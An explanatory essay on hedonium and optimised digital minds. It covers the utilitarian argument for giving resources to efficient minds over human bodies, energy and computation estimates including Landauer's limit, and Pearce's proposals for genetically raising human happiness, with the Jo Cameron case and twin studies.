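# Hedonium, optimised minds and the cost of keeping human bodies

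## What is hedonium, and what is the argument for making it?

Hedonium is hypothetical matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy or mass. Nobody has built any, and *illusionists should try to build hedonium* points out that nobody has laid out a blueprint for it either. The idea belongs to utilitarian ethics and the study of the long-term future, where it matters because of an argument about resources. If a civilisation wanted a future with as much well-being as possible, and other arrangements of matter could turn energy into well-being far more efficiently than a human body can, it would spend very little of its energy on human bodies. It would use nearly everything else within reach, including stars, to run minds of a different design.

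### The vocabulary

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) gave a detailed picture of hedonium in *Superintelligence*. He imagined an AI with pleasure as its only final goal and considered how it might save computing resources. It would leave out every mental faculty that isn't needed for pleasure. It might simulate only the brain's reward circuitry, with no memory, perception, executive function or language. It might also run that simulation coarsely, look up the results of common computations instead of repeating them, and let many minds share most of the same machinery. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how hard a near-ideal future is to reach, describe a brief, simple experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube.

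Computronium, the hardware in these scenarios, is matter arranged to compute as efficiently as physics allows. One well-known version is a set of nested shells of processors around a star, powered by the star's entire output. These processors could run different kinds of programs, including weather forecasts and simulations of bliss.

Utilitronium is an older and looser word. LessWrong (2010), a wiki entry on a forum about rationality and AI, explained it as matter optimised for utility under any given set of values, so for a machine whose only goal is paperclips, utilitronium is paperclips. The entry added that no uniform substance would be best for more complex values. According to *Hedonium*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, people sometimes use "hedonium" and "utilitronium" as synonyms, but utilitronium can also mean whatever a utilitarian takes to be good,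 such as satisfied preferences.

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer, whether it was copied from a human brain or designed from scratch. A woman whose scanned brain now runs in a data centre, with her memories, friendships and bad moods intact, is a digital mind, but nobody has designed her to be happy. An optimised mind is one designed to get as much well-being as possible from its resources. It could live a thousand years of experience in one calendar year, never tire of its friends and delight in difficult work. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) uses the term super-beneficiary for any being that draws well-being from resources with superhuman efficiency. Hedonium is the extreme case, the optimised mind that a designer who cares only about pleasure would make.

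Optimised minds could be biological rather than digital. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions* (2025) takes an example from Ned Beauman's novel *Venomous Lumpsucker*, in which a character engineers gnats called yayflies. The larva feeds on kelp, and the adult emerges already pregnant. She lays her eggs and then, having no mouth, spends her few remaining hours flying towards the horizon in intense joy. Her designer has cut out almost everything else a gnat's brain does to make room for the joy.

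### What counts as well-being, and how it adds up

Whether it would be good to fill a galaxy with yayflies depends on what well-being is. Philosophers have three main accounts. Hedonists think well-being depends only on how good or bad one's conscious experiences are. Preference-satisfactionists think it depends on getting what one wants. On an objective list view, goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty also make a life go better. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that the three accounts have similar practical implications today, because money, health and education tend to make life better on all three. The implications would diverge once a civilisation could design its own beings. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future full of "happiness machines", which are blissful but have no autonomy or growth. A hedonist might regard any other use of the resources as waste,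 while someone with an objective list view might think that future had lost almost everything of value.

*Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future*, a forum essay, finds the same split in ordinary talk of happiness, which can refer to pleasure or to happy lives. At present, more pleasure usually means more happy lives, but with advanced technology people could produce pleasure without producing anything much like a life.

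The argument also involves adding up well-being across beings. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook, defines the total view as the view that one outcome is better than another exactly when it contains more total well-being. On this view, creating a happy being adds to the value of the world, just as improving an existing life does.

### The argument

With these terms in place the case for optimised minds takes five lines.

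1. Minds can run on many kinds of matter, computers among them. This is a claim about nature, though it leans on the philosophy of mind.
2. Some arrangements of matter yield far more well-being per joule than human bodies do. The joules are a matter of physics; what counts as well-being is a matter of ethics.
3. More well-being makes the future better, without limit, and nothing else matters enough to outweigh it. This is a moral claim.
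4. Matter and energy are finite, and human bodies compete with other minds for them. This is a physical claim.
5. So the best future uses nearly all its matter and energy for the most efficient minds.

The last step is arithmetic. Let *E* be the available energy, *h* the share that goes to people with biological bodies, *a* the well-being that a joule yields in a human body, and *b* the well-being it yields in the most efficient mind. Total well-being is then

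*W* = *E* × [*h* × *a* + (1 − *h*) × *b*].

If *b* is larger than *a*, each joule moved from bodies to efficient minds adds *b* − *a* to *W*, no matter how many have already been moved. *W* is therefore greatest when *h* is zero.

The argument depends on a linear view of value, on which twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that, on this view, there must be a single most value-efficient arrangement of resources, and the best future contains as many copies of it as possible. They leave open what that arrangement is. It could be the sugar cube or a whole planet with a long history, so the five-line argument leads to hedonium only for someone who is also a hedonist. On a bounded view, where value approaches a ceiling, a civilisation already near the ceiling could devote a great deal of its resources to less efficient lives and lose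 almost no value.

One premise, that minds on computers are possible, has wide support among people who work on the question. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 researchers, forecasters and other specialists how likely it is that a computer system could have subjective experience at all, and the median answer was 90%. The survey is weaker evidence than that figure suggests, because they recruited partly through groups that already study digital minds, and they warn that their sample probably has too many people who find such minds plausible or important. Shulman and Bostrom endorse a moral principle, substrate non-discrimination, which holds that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. The principle applies only when two beings have the same experience, so it doesn't help us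 decide whether a computer has any.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the possible efficiency gain by supposing that the energy that sustains one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. The same energy would then support 120 years of digital life for each year of human life, before counting any gains from making the digital minds happier. The gains do not depend on hedonism. If wellbeing consists in satisfying preferences, a designer could create minds with preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish that a certain red button be pressed at least once. Some theories don't count such trivial preferences, but the designer could instead build minds that want love, knowledge and company, and satisfy those wants in virtual reality using few resources. On objective list theories, the designer could create minds with more and deeper friendships than a human has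 time for.

More people hold the moral premise than its wording suggests. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argued that someone who values noble character, relationships and beauty should still regard unused cosmic resources as an enormous loss, as long as they think that one person's welfare counts no less because many others are happy too, and that later welfare counts as much as earlier welfare. *hedonium is ai alignment*, a post arguing that hedonium should be the goal for advanced AI, tries to prove that value does add up this way. It argues that conscious experiences describe a world completely and that nothing beyond them can matter, so their values simply add. The last step does not follow, because whether a thousand experiences are all alike is a fact about those experiences, and a person who values variety can accept the complete description and care about that fact.

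Shulman and Bostrom use a basic income to illustrate the competition between humans and digital minds. If a state pays everybody an equal stipend and digital minds can copy themselves quickly, the stipend soon falls below what a human needs to survive. If the state instead gives the money to whoever would benefit most, it goes to the digital minds, because the sum that would keep a human alive for a day would keep a digital mind running for a year.

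Schwitzgebel runs the whole argument in miniature with the yayflies. Suppose that for the cost of sustaining one person a kelp farm can produce a hundred million of them a day, each with a millionth of the pleasure of a human lifetime, and that there is only a 0.1% chance that they feel anything. Over a generous human lifespan of 100,000 days the expected pleasure is

0.001 × 100,000,000 × 100,000 × 0.000001 = 10,000 human lifetimes.

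(Schwitzgebel gives the total as a thousand, but this error doesn't affect his argument.) The inputs are all stipulated, so the total is not evidence about real insects. Schwitzgebel argues that anyone who recoils from putting the farm before the person has a reason to doubt classical utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximise pleasure minus pain. A commenter objected that giving up classical utilitarianism is not enough, since the same calculation applies to anyone who thinks that pleasure is good and that more welfare is better. This seems half right. Such a person has to admit that the gnats are worth having, but can still hold that the human has a claim to live that no number of gnats overrides. For the same reason, someone could accept all five lines about which future is best and still deny that anyone may bring it about by taking what existing people need.

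### Where the idea came from

The idea of redesigning matter for happiness is older than the word "hedonium". In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, the philosopher David Pearce (1995) predicted that genetic engineering and nanotechnology would abolish suffering and that "matter and energy will get sculpted into perpetually life-loving super-beings". He foresaw purposeful lives on what he calls gradients of bliss, where happiness varies with events but never falls below the pleasant. He was not describing hedonium, and he set aside undirected bliss, typified by the laboratory rat that presses a lever to stimulate its own brain.

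The argument's cosmic scale comes from Bostrom's 2003 paper. He points out that suns are heating empty space, and that an advanced civilisation could use that energy to support worthwhile lives. He estimates that each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives, even if all were biological. He does not use the word hedonium, and he recommends care over speed, because for a utilitarian, cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

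Carl Shulman coined the word hedonium in March 2012. *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (Shulman, 2012) uses it for computronium that produces the most pleasure per unit of energy, and uses dolorium for the equivalent for pain. Shulman asked whether a hedonistic utilitarian should expect a colonised galaxy to be good on balance. If a civilisation spent a sizeable share of its resources on either substance, human and animal life would be negligible in the total. The galaxy's expected net value would then be roughly the expected amount of hedonium times its yield of pleasure, minus the expected amount of dolorium times its yield of pain.

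Shulman's default guess was that the yields of pleasure and pain are equal. Deadly injury may hurt more than sex pleases because an animal loses far more offspring by dying than it gains from one mating, but an engineer could ignore that difference. A commenter replied that severe pain is easy to induce and pleasure is hard. Shulman attributed this to how evolution wired animals, which is reasonable but doesn't show that the yields are equal.

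Two years later, Bostrom used hedonium in his book to illustrate what a pleasure-maximising AI might do. Others have treated making it as a possible duty. In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, Pearce (2019) argued that classical utilitarians seem committed to launching self-copying probes that spread at close to the speed of light and turn whatever they reach into bliss. Pearce does not share this commitment, and has written on HedWeb that negative utilitarianism, which gives priority to ending suffering, implies no such obligation.

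The anonymous post *Encouraging a hedonium shockwave as a long term cause area* endorses the idea. The writer says the proposal is not meant to make utilitarianism look absurd, and argues that making such a shockwave even slightly more likely would do more good than almost anything else a person could do now. The replies were unenthusiastic. One commenter argued that work on human survival and spaceflight would serve the goal better than researching hedonium centuries too early. Another thought that converting nearly the whole accessible universe would require extraordinary confidence in one's ethics.

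### Two questions about human bodies

That same post limits the conversion to unthinking matter outside solar systems that contain life, so that people could carry on with art and culture in case there is more to existence than pleasure. Pearce suggested a similar compromise, a small island of minds on gradients of bliss in a universe otherwise made of utilitronium, and Bostrom has suggested sparing the Milky Way.

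Whether to keep some people in human bodies is thus a different question from whether bodies like ours should be the main form of life, and by the formula above, the second option loses far more well-being. A human reserve, meaning the matter and energy set aside for people with biological bodies, reduces the achievable well-being by at most the reserve's share of resources. If the reserve is a millionth of all resources, the loss is less than a millionth. But if bodies get 99% of resources and efficient minds produce 120 times as much well-being per joule, the future holds about 2% of the well-being it could have held.

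A strict maximiser would refuse to leave humanity even a millionth of the resources. Shulman and Bostrom say that on a simple utilitarian view, once super-beneficiaries exist, we ought to hand over everything and let humanity perish when it is no longer useful. But few people who argue about hedonium are that strict, and they mostly disagree about what to do with the other 99.9999%. One person who replied to the shockwave proposal was happy for enthusiasts to make hedonium with their own part of the universe, but wanted much of the rest to become art, culture and "diverse conscious beings", a wish that doesn't require the beings to have human bodies.

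## How many minds could the same energy support without human bodies?

Bostrom's 2003 paper has an early numerical answer, for the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies to which the Milky Way belongs. He assumed that it contains about 10¹³ stars. From a manuscript by Robert Bradbury he took the estimate that a planet-sized computer, built with advanced nanotechnology and running on a star's output, could perform 10⁴² operations per second. He put the processing power of a human brain at 10¹⁷ operations per second or less, and thought that simulating the mind's surroundings would add little. The supercluster could then run

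10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

digital minds at once. Bostrom also gave a more cautious figure that doesn't depend on digital minds at all. If an average star can support 10¹⁰ people with biological bodies, the supercluster could hold

10¹³ × 10¹⁰ = 10²³

of them. That makes 10¹⁵ digital minds, a million billion, for each biological human.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom revised both totals to count all the lives that could ever be lived in the part of the universe we can reach. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) restate the result in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They write that between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ reachable stars could support roughly 10³⁵ biological lives or 10⁵⁸ digital ones, which raises the ratio to 10²³. Newberry (2021) found a much smaller ratio in *How many lives does the future hold?*, a technical report for the Global Priorities Institute. He estimated that the Solar System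 could support about 2 × 10¹⁹ biological humans or 10²³ digital people at any one time, a ratio of 5,000, or closer to 10⁴ before rounding.

### Why the ratios disagree

These estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁹, almost entirely because they allot different amounts of starlight to each mind, not because they disagree about people or computers. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Dividing that by the number of minds each estimate places around a star gives the following power per mind.

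| Estimate | Starlight per digital mind | Starlight per biological human | Digital minds or lives per biological one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2003 | 40 W | 4 × 10¹⁶ W | 10¹⁵ |
| *Superintelligence*, 2014 | 0.001 W | 4 × 10¹⁸ W | 10²³ |
| Newberry, 2021 | 2,000 W | 1.6 × 10⁷ W | about 10⁴ |

In the 2003 estimate, a digital mind uses about 40 watts. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and a whole body on about 100, so Bostrom's computers are roughly as energy-efficient as human biology. The factor of 10¹⁵ comes almost entirely from comparing digital minds that use a star's whole output with the population of one Earth, which leaves nearly all of its star's light to escape into space. If the star's entire output went into human metabolism at 100 watts per person, it would support 3.8 × 10²⁴ people, and the digital advantage would shrink from a factor of 10¹⁵ to less than three.

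The 2014 ratio is larger for three reasons. First, the computers are much better. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group post on the book, gives a total of 10⁸⁵ operations for 10⁵⁸ lives, or 10²⁷ operations per life. Spread over 10²⁰ stars that each shine for about 10¹⁸ seconds, that is 10⁴⁷ operations per second per star, 100,000 times the 2003 figure. But each mind needs about three times as much computation as before, so a star runs only some 30,000 times as many minds. Second, the biological population is 100 times smaller, because Bostrom now assumed that only a tenth of stars have a habitable planet and that each of those planets holds a billion people. Third, the digital minds last as long as the stars do, about 30 times longer than the billion years he allowed the planets. Multiplying 10¹⁵ by 30,000, 100 and 30 gives roughly 10²³.

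Newberry assumes that computers turn energy into consciousness at the same rate as brains do, so each digital person runs on 20 watts. Newberry allots digital people only 1% of the Sun's output, which is why the table shows 2,000 watts, and gives biological humans all of it. The Sun emits about two billion times the power that reaches Earth, so if Earth can support 11 billion people, the whole Solar System can support about 20 billion billion. If both populations had received the same share of sunlight, the ratio would have been nearly 800,000.

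Newberry cautions that Bostrom's 2014 totals don't give a scaling law of 10²³ digital lives per biological life, but still takes them to show that digital people could be far more resource-efficient. The totals are poor evidence for that because the biological one assumes people live only on naturally habitable planets. A civilisation able to enclose a star in computers could presumably house people elsewhere, and Bostrom noted that rotating space habitats would raise the biological total by many orders of magnitude.

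Newberry's figure of 10²⁵ biological people for the Milky Way is too low to use. The report describes it as the Solar System's capacity multiplied by the number of stars, but 2 × 10¹⁹ people per star and at least 10¹¹ stars give about 2 × 10³⁰. The same error affects the figure for the affectable universe (the region we could ever reach), which is 10³⁵ people in the report but about 10⁴⁰ by its own method. It also makes the ratio of digital to biological people appear to rise from 10⁴ in the Solar System to 10⁹ in the Milky Way, though adding more stars of the same kind can't change the ratio. Newberry's sample inputs for a simulation of the future also use 10⁹. The figure for Earth has a smaller error. The report gets 140 trillion digital people by dividing the available power by 12 watts each, but at the stated 20 watts the figure would be about 87 trillion.

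### What a body costs

A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses just under 100 watts on average. About a fifth of that goes to the brain, and the rest keeps the heart, liver, kidneys and muscles going. The forum post *Brain efficiency much more than you wanted to know* uses about the same figure for the human body and estimates that a simulated person running on a graphics processor would draw a kilowatt, ten times as much.

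People on Earth take up far more energy than they burn. About 173,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the planet, or 16 million watts per person for a population of 11 billion. Human metabolism uses only one part in 160,000 of that. Clouds and ice reflect much of the rest, most of what remains warms oceans and land where nobody grows food, and even a well-tended field stores only about 1% of its sunlight in the crop. Each person's share also depends on the size of the population. Newberry reports that published estimates of how many people Earth could support range from two billion to thousands of billions, and at a thousand billion the share would be about 170,000 watts.

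A system designed to feed people from as little sunlight as possible could use far less than Earth does. If crops in a space habitat turned 1% of the light that mirrors shone on them into food, feeding one person would take 10,000 watts of sunlight, about 1,600 times less than the 16 million watts per person that Earth uses now. Synthetic food might need even less. If solar panels turned 20% of sunlight into electricity, and microbes or chemical plants turned 25% of that electricity into food, the whole process would be 5% efficient. Feeding one person would then take 2,000 watts of sunlight, about 8,000 times less than on Earth now.

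An allowance of 10,000 watts of sunlight per person would cover synthetic food and leave 1,600 watts of electricity for heating, air, water and everything else. That is slightly more electricity than the average American uses today. Building the habitats also takes energy, though Newberry notes that it takes less far from strong gravity and weather. At 10,000 watts per person, the Sun could support nearly 4 × 10²² people, about 2,000 times Newberry's figure, so a human reserve of a given population would need about 1/2,000 as much sunlight as that figure implies.

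Each of these people would use 500 times as much power as one of Newberry's 20-watt digital minds. That is not far from Shulman and Bostrom's illustration of 120 digital life-years for each human one, which at this allowance would mean about 80 watts per digital mind. Better farming can narrow the gap further, but it can't take a body below the 100 watts it burns, which is only five times what its brain uses. To beat a body at that minimum by more than a factor of five, computers would have to do a brain's work on less power than a brain.

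### How much computation a mind needs

How far below 20 watts a digital mind could run depends on how much computing it needs, and estimates vary widely. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) summarises an investigation, based on interviews with more than 30 experts, into how much computing power would match the brain at its tasks. The full report, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measures computation in floating-point operations (additions, multiplications and the like) per second. Its main method counts the signals passing between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each receives a signal about 0.1 to 1 times a second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

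Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough, and put the chance that the task takes more than 10²¹ at less than 10%. The true number could lie above the main range if single neurons do complicated computations in their branches, or if synapses need updating every millisecond whether or not a signal arrives. It could lie below the range if groups of neurons duplicate computations to overcome noise, which a digital computer would not need to do. Arbital's reference page *Cosmic endowment* gives 10¹⁶, which is within the range, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 synapses per neuron and 100 operations per second per synapse. It also notes that 100 operations per second may not capture what a synapse does.

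Copying a particular brain could take much more computing power than matching its abilities. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" and repeats a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second from a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation. The uncertainty is about which biological details matter. The report works out the computing demands of two fairly simple models, one with neurons that just add up inputs and fire, the other with each neuron divided into five electrically active compartments. Both fit on the largest existing computer clusters, but they leave out the long-term changes in synapses, so the resulting minds couldn't form new memories.

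None of these estimates shows whether a machine that matches the brain's abilities would feel anything. They are also for human-like minds, and a mind designed for well-being might need less computation, or more if its designers wanted it to have a richer life.

### The least energy a computation can use

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer tied computation to heat. A bit that might be 0 or 1 has two possible states. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, which leaves only one. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow the total number of possible states of the computer and its surroundings to shrink, so the surroundings have to take up the difference, and they do so as heat. The least heat per erased bit is

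*E* = *k* × *T* × ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, *T* is the temperature of the surroundings and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, *E* is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Most physicists accept the principle, and experiments on microscopic particles have measured erasure costs close to it.

A mind's minimum power is *E* times the number of bits it erases per second. One erased bit per operation is an optimistic assumption. Open Philanthropy cites an estimate that the most efficient current designs for multiplying two *n*-bit numbers erase 8*n*² bits, or 512 bits for 8-bit numbers. The table gives the minimum power at 300 K for 1 and 512 erased bits per operation.

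| Operations per second | Basis | 1 bit erased per operation | 512 bits erased per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Low end of the main range | 0.00000003 W | 0.000015 W |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith's best guess | 0.000003 W | 0.0015 W |
| 10¹⁷ | High end, and Bostrom's 2003 figure | 0.0003 W | 0.15 W |
| 10²¹ | Carlsmith's "unlikely" threshold | 3 W | 1,500 W |

On the best guess, with 512 bits erased per operation, the 100 watts that one human body uses could run nearly 70,000 digital minds. If a mind took 10²¹ operations a second, with the same 512 bits, one digital mind would use as much power as 15 bodies. If it took 10³⁰ operations a second, it would need at least 3 billion watts, which is far more than a human body uses and about 180 times one person's share of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

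There is good reason to doubt that last case, because the brain obeys Landauer's limit too. Open Philanthropy calculates that on 20 watts at body temperature, it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. A simulation that needs 10³⁰ operations a second is probably spending nearly all of them on imitating chemistry, and a designer who understood what the chemistry was for could drop most of them. This isn't proof, because a brain could in principle do useful work without erasing anything. But its parts seem far too wasteful for that, since a single cortical signal dissipates more than ten billion times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit.

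Landauer's limit also shows how ambitious Bostrom's two computers were. The 2003 machine uses about 130,000 times the minimum energy for each operation. If each operation erases only one bit, the 2014 machine uses 1.3 times the minimum, which makes it almost perfectly efficient. If each operation erased 512 bits, the total of 10⁵⁸ lives would fall to about 2 × 10⁵⁵.

Present hardware is far from either. Open Philanthropy's example is the V100, a graphics processor from 2017 that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second on 300 watts. It uses about a billion times the Landauer minimum per operation. Ten of them would reach Carlsmith's best guess and use as much power as 30 bodies. Newer chips are more efficient, but ordinary transistors still use about a million times the Landauer minimum each time they switch, according to *RENESIS* (Thornton, 2026), a paper on designing low-energy circuits. One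 multiplication takes thousands of switches. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a simplified model on the scale of a human brain that ran on 14,000 graphics processors. At a few hundred watts each, those would draw several million watts.

Open Philanthropy reports a prediction that conventional chips will stop improving when they use between 1,000 and 100,000 times the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. At 10¹⁵ operations a second and 512 bits erased per operation, a mind would then need between 1.5 and 150 watts, a range from well below the power use of a human brain to about one and a half times that of a human body. These figures also leave out the energy needed to move data. Zanichelli and colleagues found that memory and the links between chips, which have improved much more slowly than processors, are now the main bottleneck for large brain simulations. A large energy advantage over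 keeping human bodies fed therefore depends on something better than conventional chips.

Colder computers could support more minds with the same energy, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature. At 30 K, that minimum is a tenth of what it is at 300 K. The difficulty is getting rid of the heat, since a surface at a tenth of the temperature radiates only one ten-thousandth as much power per square metre. A shell that radiated the Sun's whole output at 300 K would have a radius about 1.7 times the distance from Earth to the Sun. At 30 K, the radius would have to be about 170 times that distance, and a shell of the same thickness would need 10,000 times as much material.

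### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies to erasing bits, so a computer that never erased any could in principle use less energy than the limit. A reversible computer keeps enough information at every step to run backwards. In the 1970s, the physicist Charles Bennett showed how it can avoid filling its memory with intermediate results. It computes the answer, copies it, then runs the computation in reverse until the working memory is blank again. Any computation can be done this way, and the energy wasted approaches zero as the steps are made slower.

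*Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (Thumann and Soloveichik, 2026) calculates how much energy a computation needs when time and memory are limited. It treats a computation as a sequence of states, each calculated from the one before, with room to store only a fixed number at once. The computer can remove an old state either by erasing it or by reversing the steps that led to it. Reversing avoids the energy loss from erasure but takes extra steps, and each step done in a finite time also wastes some energy. With little memory, the computer has to recompute states it has already removed, and the number of extra steps grows quickly. When the memory is just large enough for a computation with no erasures, making room for one more state doubles the length of computation that fits but nearly triples the number of steps.

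They proved that the most energy-efficient way to run a long computation is to repeat a reversible stretch followed by one erasure. The best length for the stretch depends on how much energy an erasure takes compared with a reversible step. If erasing a state takes less energy than one reversible step, the computer should erase each state immediately, and extra memory saves no energy. Even when an erasure takes five times as much energy as a step, a schedule that minimises erasures can use more energy than one that erases every state. At very slow speeds, reversible computing uses far less energy. With room for 12 states, the energy per step falls towards 1/1,024 of the Landauer limit for erasing a state. The model leaves out the energy needed to store bits, route signals and drive the clock, so a real machine would use more.

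Thornton's circuits show how engineers might get part of the way. An ordinary chip throws away the charge on a wire whenever a signal falls, and loses the same energy however slowly it switches. An adiabatic circuit changes its voltage gradually, returning most of the charge to the supply. Doubling the time for each switch roughly halves the energy lost, until leakage, which grows with time, becomes the main loss. Such a circuit still loses the full charge if it erases a bit, so avoiding erasure starts to save energy at about a million times Landauer's limit. But Thornton expects these circuits to suit repetitive calculations better than general-purpose processors, because they slow down almost in proportion to the energy they save.

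Running slowly to save energy might be less of a drawback for a digital mind than for a phone, since a mind running at a tenth of the usual speed need not notice the difference. As long as the energy wasted per step falls in proportion to speed, such a mind would use a tenth of the energy for each year it experiences. It would draw only a hundredth of the power, so the same star could run 100 times as many minds and produce ten times as much experience per calendar year. That would take 100 times as much hardware, and a civilisation that slowed its minds far enough would run out of matter to build hardware before it ran out of starlight. People with biological bodies can't make the same trade while they are awake and active, because their metabolism uses about 100 watts however slowly they are willing to live.

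## How much better off could minds be made, inside human bodies and outside them?

The well-being a joule yields depends on how much experience it supports and how good that experience is. Computers may support much more experience per joule than biological bodies. The quality of experience could rise in biological bodies too, and David Pearce has campaigned for that since 1995.

### Happier human bodies

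The hedonistic imperative, named after Pearce's manifesto, is the claim that people ought to use biotechnology to abolish suffering throughout the living world and then keep making life better. In the manifesto's abstract, on HedWeb, Pearce writes that pain and malaise evolved because they helped our ancestors' genes to spread. He expects a motivational system based on inherited gradients of bliss to replace them.

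Most attempts to make people happier change their circumstances. Pearce (2017), in *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?*, argues that this has a limited effect because each person has a hedonic set point, a level of mood they return to after good and bad events. He thinks that even with unlimited wealth, eternal youth and virtual reality, people might feel little better on average than hunter-gatherers did, unless the brain's reward system were also changed. He admits that this is hard to prove.

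Pearce considers three ways to make that change. Electrodes in the reward system would give intense pleasure that never fades, but he thinks they would leave people unable to respond to the world. Drugs could lift mood, but people would need them from birth. In *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness* (Pearce and Raal, 2025), he adds that the brain's mu-opioid system, which has the most influence on mood, is also the one most closely tied to addiction. He therefore prefers to edit genes. Psychiatrists use the term hyperthymic for the few people who are always exceedingly happy, though their mood still rises and falls. These people also tend to be energetic and productive. Pearce suggests giving everyone the gene variants that make them this way, perhaps in several copies. On a scale where human feeling now runs from −10 to +10, he imagines descendants whose feelings run from +70 to +100.

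### A woman who feels almost no pain

Pearce's example of a living outlier is Jo Cameron, a British woman with a rare mutation. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019) described her case, without naming her, in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide*. At 66 she had a thumb-joint operation that is normally very painful afterwards. She reported no pain, and her only painkiller after the operation was paracetamol. A badly worn hip had not hurt either. At 70 she scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident.

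Cameron has a common variant of a gene called *FAAH*, which makes an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. The variant makes the enzyme less active. She is also missing about 8,000 DNA letters just beyond *FAAH*, including the start of a neighbouring gene, *FAAH-OUT*. Her blood contained 70% more anandamide than the average for four other people. To test whether the missing DNA could be responsible, Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, cut the same stretch out of one copy of the chromosome in human kidney cells. The cells then made about half as much of the RNA from which they build the enzyme. This is good evidence that losing this stretch weakens *FAAH*, but an experiment on kidney cells can't show how it affects mood.

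The case is limited evidence for Pearce's proposal, partly because it concerns one person. Her son, who has the gap but not the common variant, is only partly insensitive to pain. Her zero scores show that she had no symptoms of anxiety or depression, but the same is true of many people who are merely content, so the scores don't show that she is anywhere near +70. She also forgets words in the middle of sentences, and she often smelled her own flesh burning before she noticed an injury. In Pearce's scheme a small dip in pleasure would replace pain as a warning, but Cameron has no such replacement. Her life shows that a person can function with very little suffering, but not whether gradients of bliss could protect a body. Pearce himself wants researchers to study people like her for hidden drawbacks.

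Researchers have tried to copy the effect with drugs that block the FAAH enzyme, but none has yet reached the clinic. Habib and colleagues cite a trial in which one such drug failed to relieve the pain of knee arthritis. Another killed a trial participant, which Mikaeili and colleagues attribute to its effects on targets other than FAAH. The geneticist James Cox, who worked on both the Habib and Mikaeili studies, still thinks gene therapy for pain is possible in theory. In *Kaip palengvinti žmonių kančias?*, an article in the Lithuanian newspaper Kauno diena, he asks where doctors should draw the line between ending chronic pain and removing a vital warning system.

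### What twins show about the set point

Twin studies test the set point in ordinary people. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary. If identical twins are more alike in happiness than fraternal twins, genes probably explain some of the differences in happiness between people. Heritability is the share of those differences that genes explain.

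The set-point idea owes much to Lykken and Tellegen's *Happiness Is a Stochastic Phenomenon* (1996), which measured well-being in several thousand middle-aged American twins. Genetic differences accounted for 44% to 52% of the variation, while income, education, marriage and religious commitment each accounted for no more than about 3%. After retesting smaller groups up to ten years later, Lykken and Tellegen estimated that the heritability of the stable part of well-being was close to 80%.

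It is easy to misread that last figure as meaning that genes fix 80% of a person's happiness. Skaug, Waaktaar and Torgersen (2026), in *Stability and Change in Wellbeing Throughout Adolescence and Its Relationship with Life Events*, followed 2,879 Norwegian twins from adolescence into early adulthood and asked them on up to three occasions to place their lives on a ten-step ladder. About 40% of the variation was stable, and genes explained 81% of that. Stable genetic differences therefore accounted for

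0.40 × 0.81 = 32%

of the variation in well-being. The remaining 60% or so fluctuated from one occasion to the next, though some of this was measurement error.

The average across many studies is similar. Bartels (2015), in *Genetics of Wellbeing and Its Components Satisfaction with Life, Happiness, and Quality of Life*, combined data on 55,974 people and found a heritability of 36%. Estimates in the studies Bartels reviewed ranged from 0 to 64%. *Genetics, personality and wellbeing*, a later paper, points out that heritability varies with culture, age and the kind of well-being. Among the Norwegian twins, it was 48% on the first occasion and 26% on the third.

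The same twins also reported which of 38 life events they had experienced in the past year. A rise in the number of bad events explained at most 1% of later changes in well-being. This fits the idea that people return to a set point, but it's a weak test. The twins filled in the questionnaires about two years apart, so short-lived effects had time to fade, and counting events gives a parent's death the same weight as a much smaller misfortune.

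A heritability of 36% would give parents who could choose their children's genes something to work with. If genetic luck follows a bell curve, a child whose genes were two standard deviations better than average would on average be

2 × √0.36 = 1.2

standard deviations happier than the mean. That is about the 88th percentile, a large gain for one person but well inside the range of people alive now. Nobody yet knows which genes to choose, either. In *Genetic predisposition for negative affect predicts mental health burden during the COVID-19 pandemic*, scores that add up the effects of many known variants explained between 0 and 5.6% of the variation in traits and symptoms.

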